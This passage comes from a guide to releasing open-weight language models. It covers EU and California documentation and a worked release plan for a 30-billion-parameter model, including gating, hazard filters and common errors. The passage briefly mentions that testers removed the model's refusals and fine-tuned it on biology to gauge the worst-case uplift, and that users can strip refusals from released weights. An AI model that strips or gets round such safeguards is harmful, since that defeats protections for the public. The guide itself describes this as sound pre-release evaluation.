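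A developer can prepare the California description and the EU summary from the same records, but the two aren't interchangeable. For example, the EU template requires a list of the largest web domains the developer collected text from. A detailed dataset list, like the one for Apertus, makes both documents easier to write.

### A worked example: a 30-billion-parameter model

Suppose a small company has trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, about a quarter of the EU threshold for systemic risk. The company filtered weapons-related text out of the training data. Biosecurity experts then tested the model after removing its refusals, training it further on biology and giving it a web browser. It could explain published laboratory methods, but scored slightly below the best existing open-weight models.

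| Component | Choice | Reason | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Vetted biology testers for six weeks, then a gated download | The worst-case version adds little to existing models | A clear lead over those models in hazardous biology |
| Base weights | Same date and gate as the final weights | Users can remove the refusals anyway | Worse results for the base model than for the final one |
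| Model card and test results | Public, with the weights | Deployers need them, and they carry little risk | Details that would help an attacker; withhold only those |
| Biology test questions and scoring guide | On request, for qualified evaluators | Good answers can contain usable instructions | Expert agreement that an old test is harmless |
| Data summary and copyright policy | Public, by the release date | The law requires them | New training data, which calls for an update |
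| Pretraining data | Public where the company has the rights; a dataset list and search tool for the rest | Outsiders can look for leaks and bias | Consent from a rights holder, or a valid legal claim |
| Documents removed as hazardous | Withheld | They would make a convenient training set for an attacker | A safety study that vetted researchers can do on the company's servers |
| Hazard filter | Method and error rates public; the classifier for vetted developers | Others can learn from it without getting a tool for finding hazardous text | Evidence that equally good classifiers are already public |
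| Ratings and conversations from people | Public only with their consent | A name or medical detail can't be recalled | Reliable anonymisation and renewed consent |
| Reasoning examples | Public for mathematics and code; biology examples reviewed first | Researchers can repeat the post-training | A review that finds hazardous steps |
| Training code, settings and logs | Public, under Apache 2.0 | They add little to misuse once the weights are out | A decision to keep the weights closed |
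| Checkpoints | Twenty behind the same gate, two with optimizer state | Researchers can follow the training at a modest storage cost | An early checkpoint with more hazardous knowledge |
| Safety classifier | Public, with the weights | It helps schools and companies protect their users | Use of the same classifier in the company's own product |

The choice for the weights matters most, because almost anyone could run this model. The weights are 60 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for working memory, and the resulting 72 gigabytes fit on one H100. Compressed to four bits, the model needs about 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. The company can't count on hardware costs to keep out individual attackers, as a developer of a much larger model might at first.

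If the testers found that the model clearly exceeded existing ones in hazardous biology, the company should offer hosted access and keep the weights. It would also have to reconsider other rows of the table, because a well-funded group with the complete code and data could repeat the final run and get roughly the model the company had withheld. At the speed the Apertus team measured, that run would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about $7 million at October's transaction price. The company could still publish the model card and most test results.

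Six weeks is an arbitrary period, so the company should write down beforehand what has to happen in that time. For example, the testers might have to complete a fixed set of experiments, and the company might have to answer every serious finding. If they need longer, the company can delay the release. It should also name someone who can stop the release and whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

### Common errors

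- A developer promises a fully open model and publishes only the weights, or says that the data will follow and gives no date. It should list each component with its status, and call the model open-weight until the rest is public.
- The developer gates the final model but leaves an equally capable checkpoint or compressed copy in a public folder.
- A page offers data "on request" without saying who qualifies, who decides or how long an answer takes. In practice this can amount to withholding the data.
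- One licence file sits at the top of the release, and nobody can tell whether it covers the code, the weights or the data.
- A developer assumes that the EU exemption covers everything and publishes no training summary or copyright policy.
- The release date is fixed before the tests begin, so a bad result can change the wording of the announcement but not the decision.
- The developer withholds a component for safety and publishes another that makes it easy to rebuild. Someone should read the finished table as an attacker would, looking for combinations.
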